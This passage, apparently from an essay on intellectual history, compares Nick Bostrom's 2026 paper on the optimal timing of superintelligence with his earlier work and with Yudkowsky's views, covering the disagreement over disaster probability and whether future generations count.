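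The answer is very different if future generations count, as they did in Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety well ahead of speed. He ended *Superintelligence* by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. In 2015 Goertzel praised him for distinguishing what is best for an individual from what is best for humanity, and wrote that an individual would much rather have a good superintelligence in 2030 than in 2300. In 2026 Bostrom examined what is best for individuals, which his book had mostly set aside.

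In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but had left that for future work that might never happen. He told one reader that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct stance. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had written about humanity's long-term future with Armstrong and Hanson, still read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

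Bostrom and Yudkowsky now disagree about the probability of disaster and about whose interests to count. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that disaster is close to certain, even Bostrom's calculation for people now alive weighs against building superintelligence, because a 1% chance of 1,000 years of life is worth less than 40 years. Bostrom's paper covers the consequences for people alive today, while his older work explains why someone who cares about later generations would accept a long delay.

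Bostrom's 2026 advice could not have been a softened version of Yudkowsky's. This is good evidence that he was thinking independently by then, but weaker evidence about 2014, since he may have changed his mind. The paper also deliberately leaves out future generations, so it does not show what he would recommend overall. However, the distinction the paper depends on was his own, and his argument about delay predates FHI.
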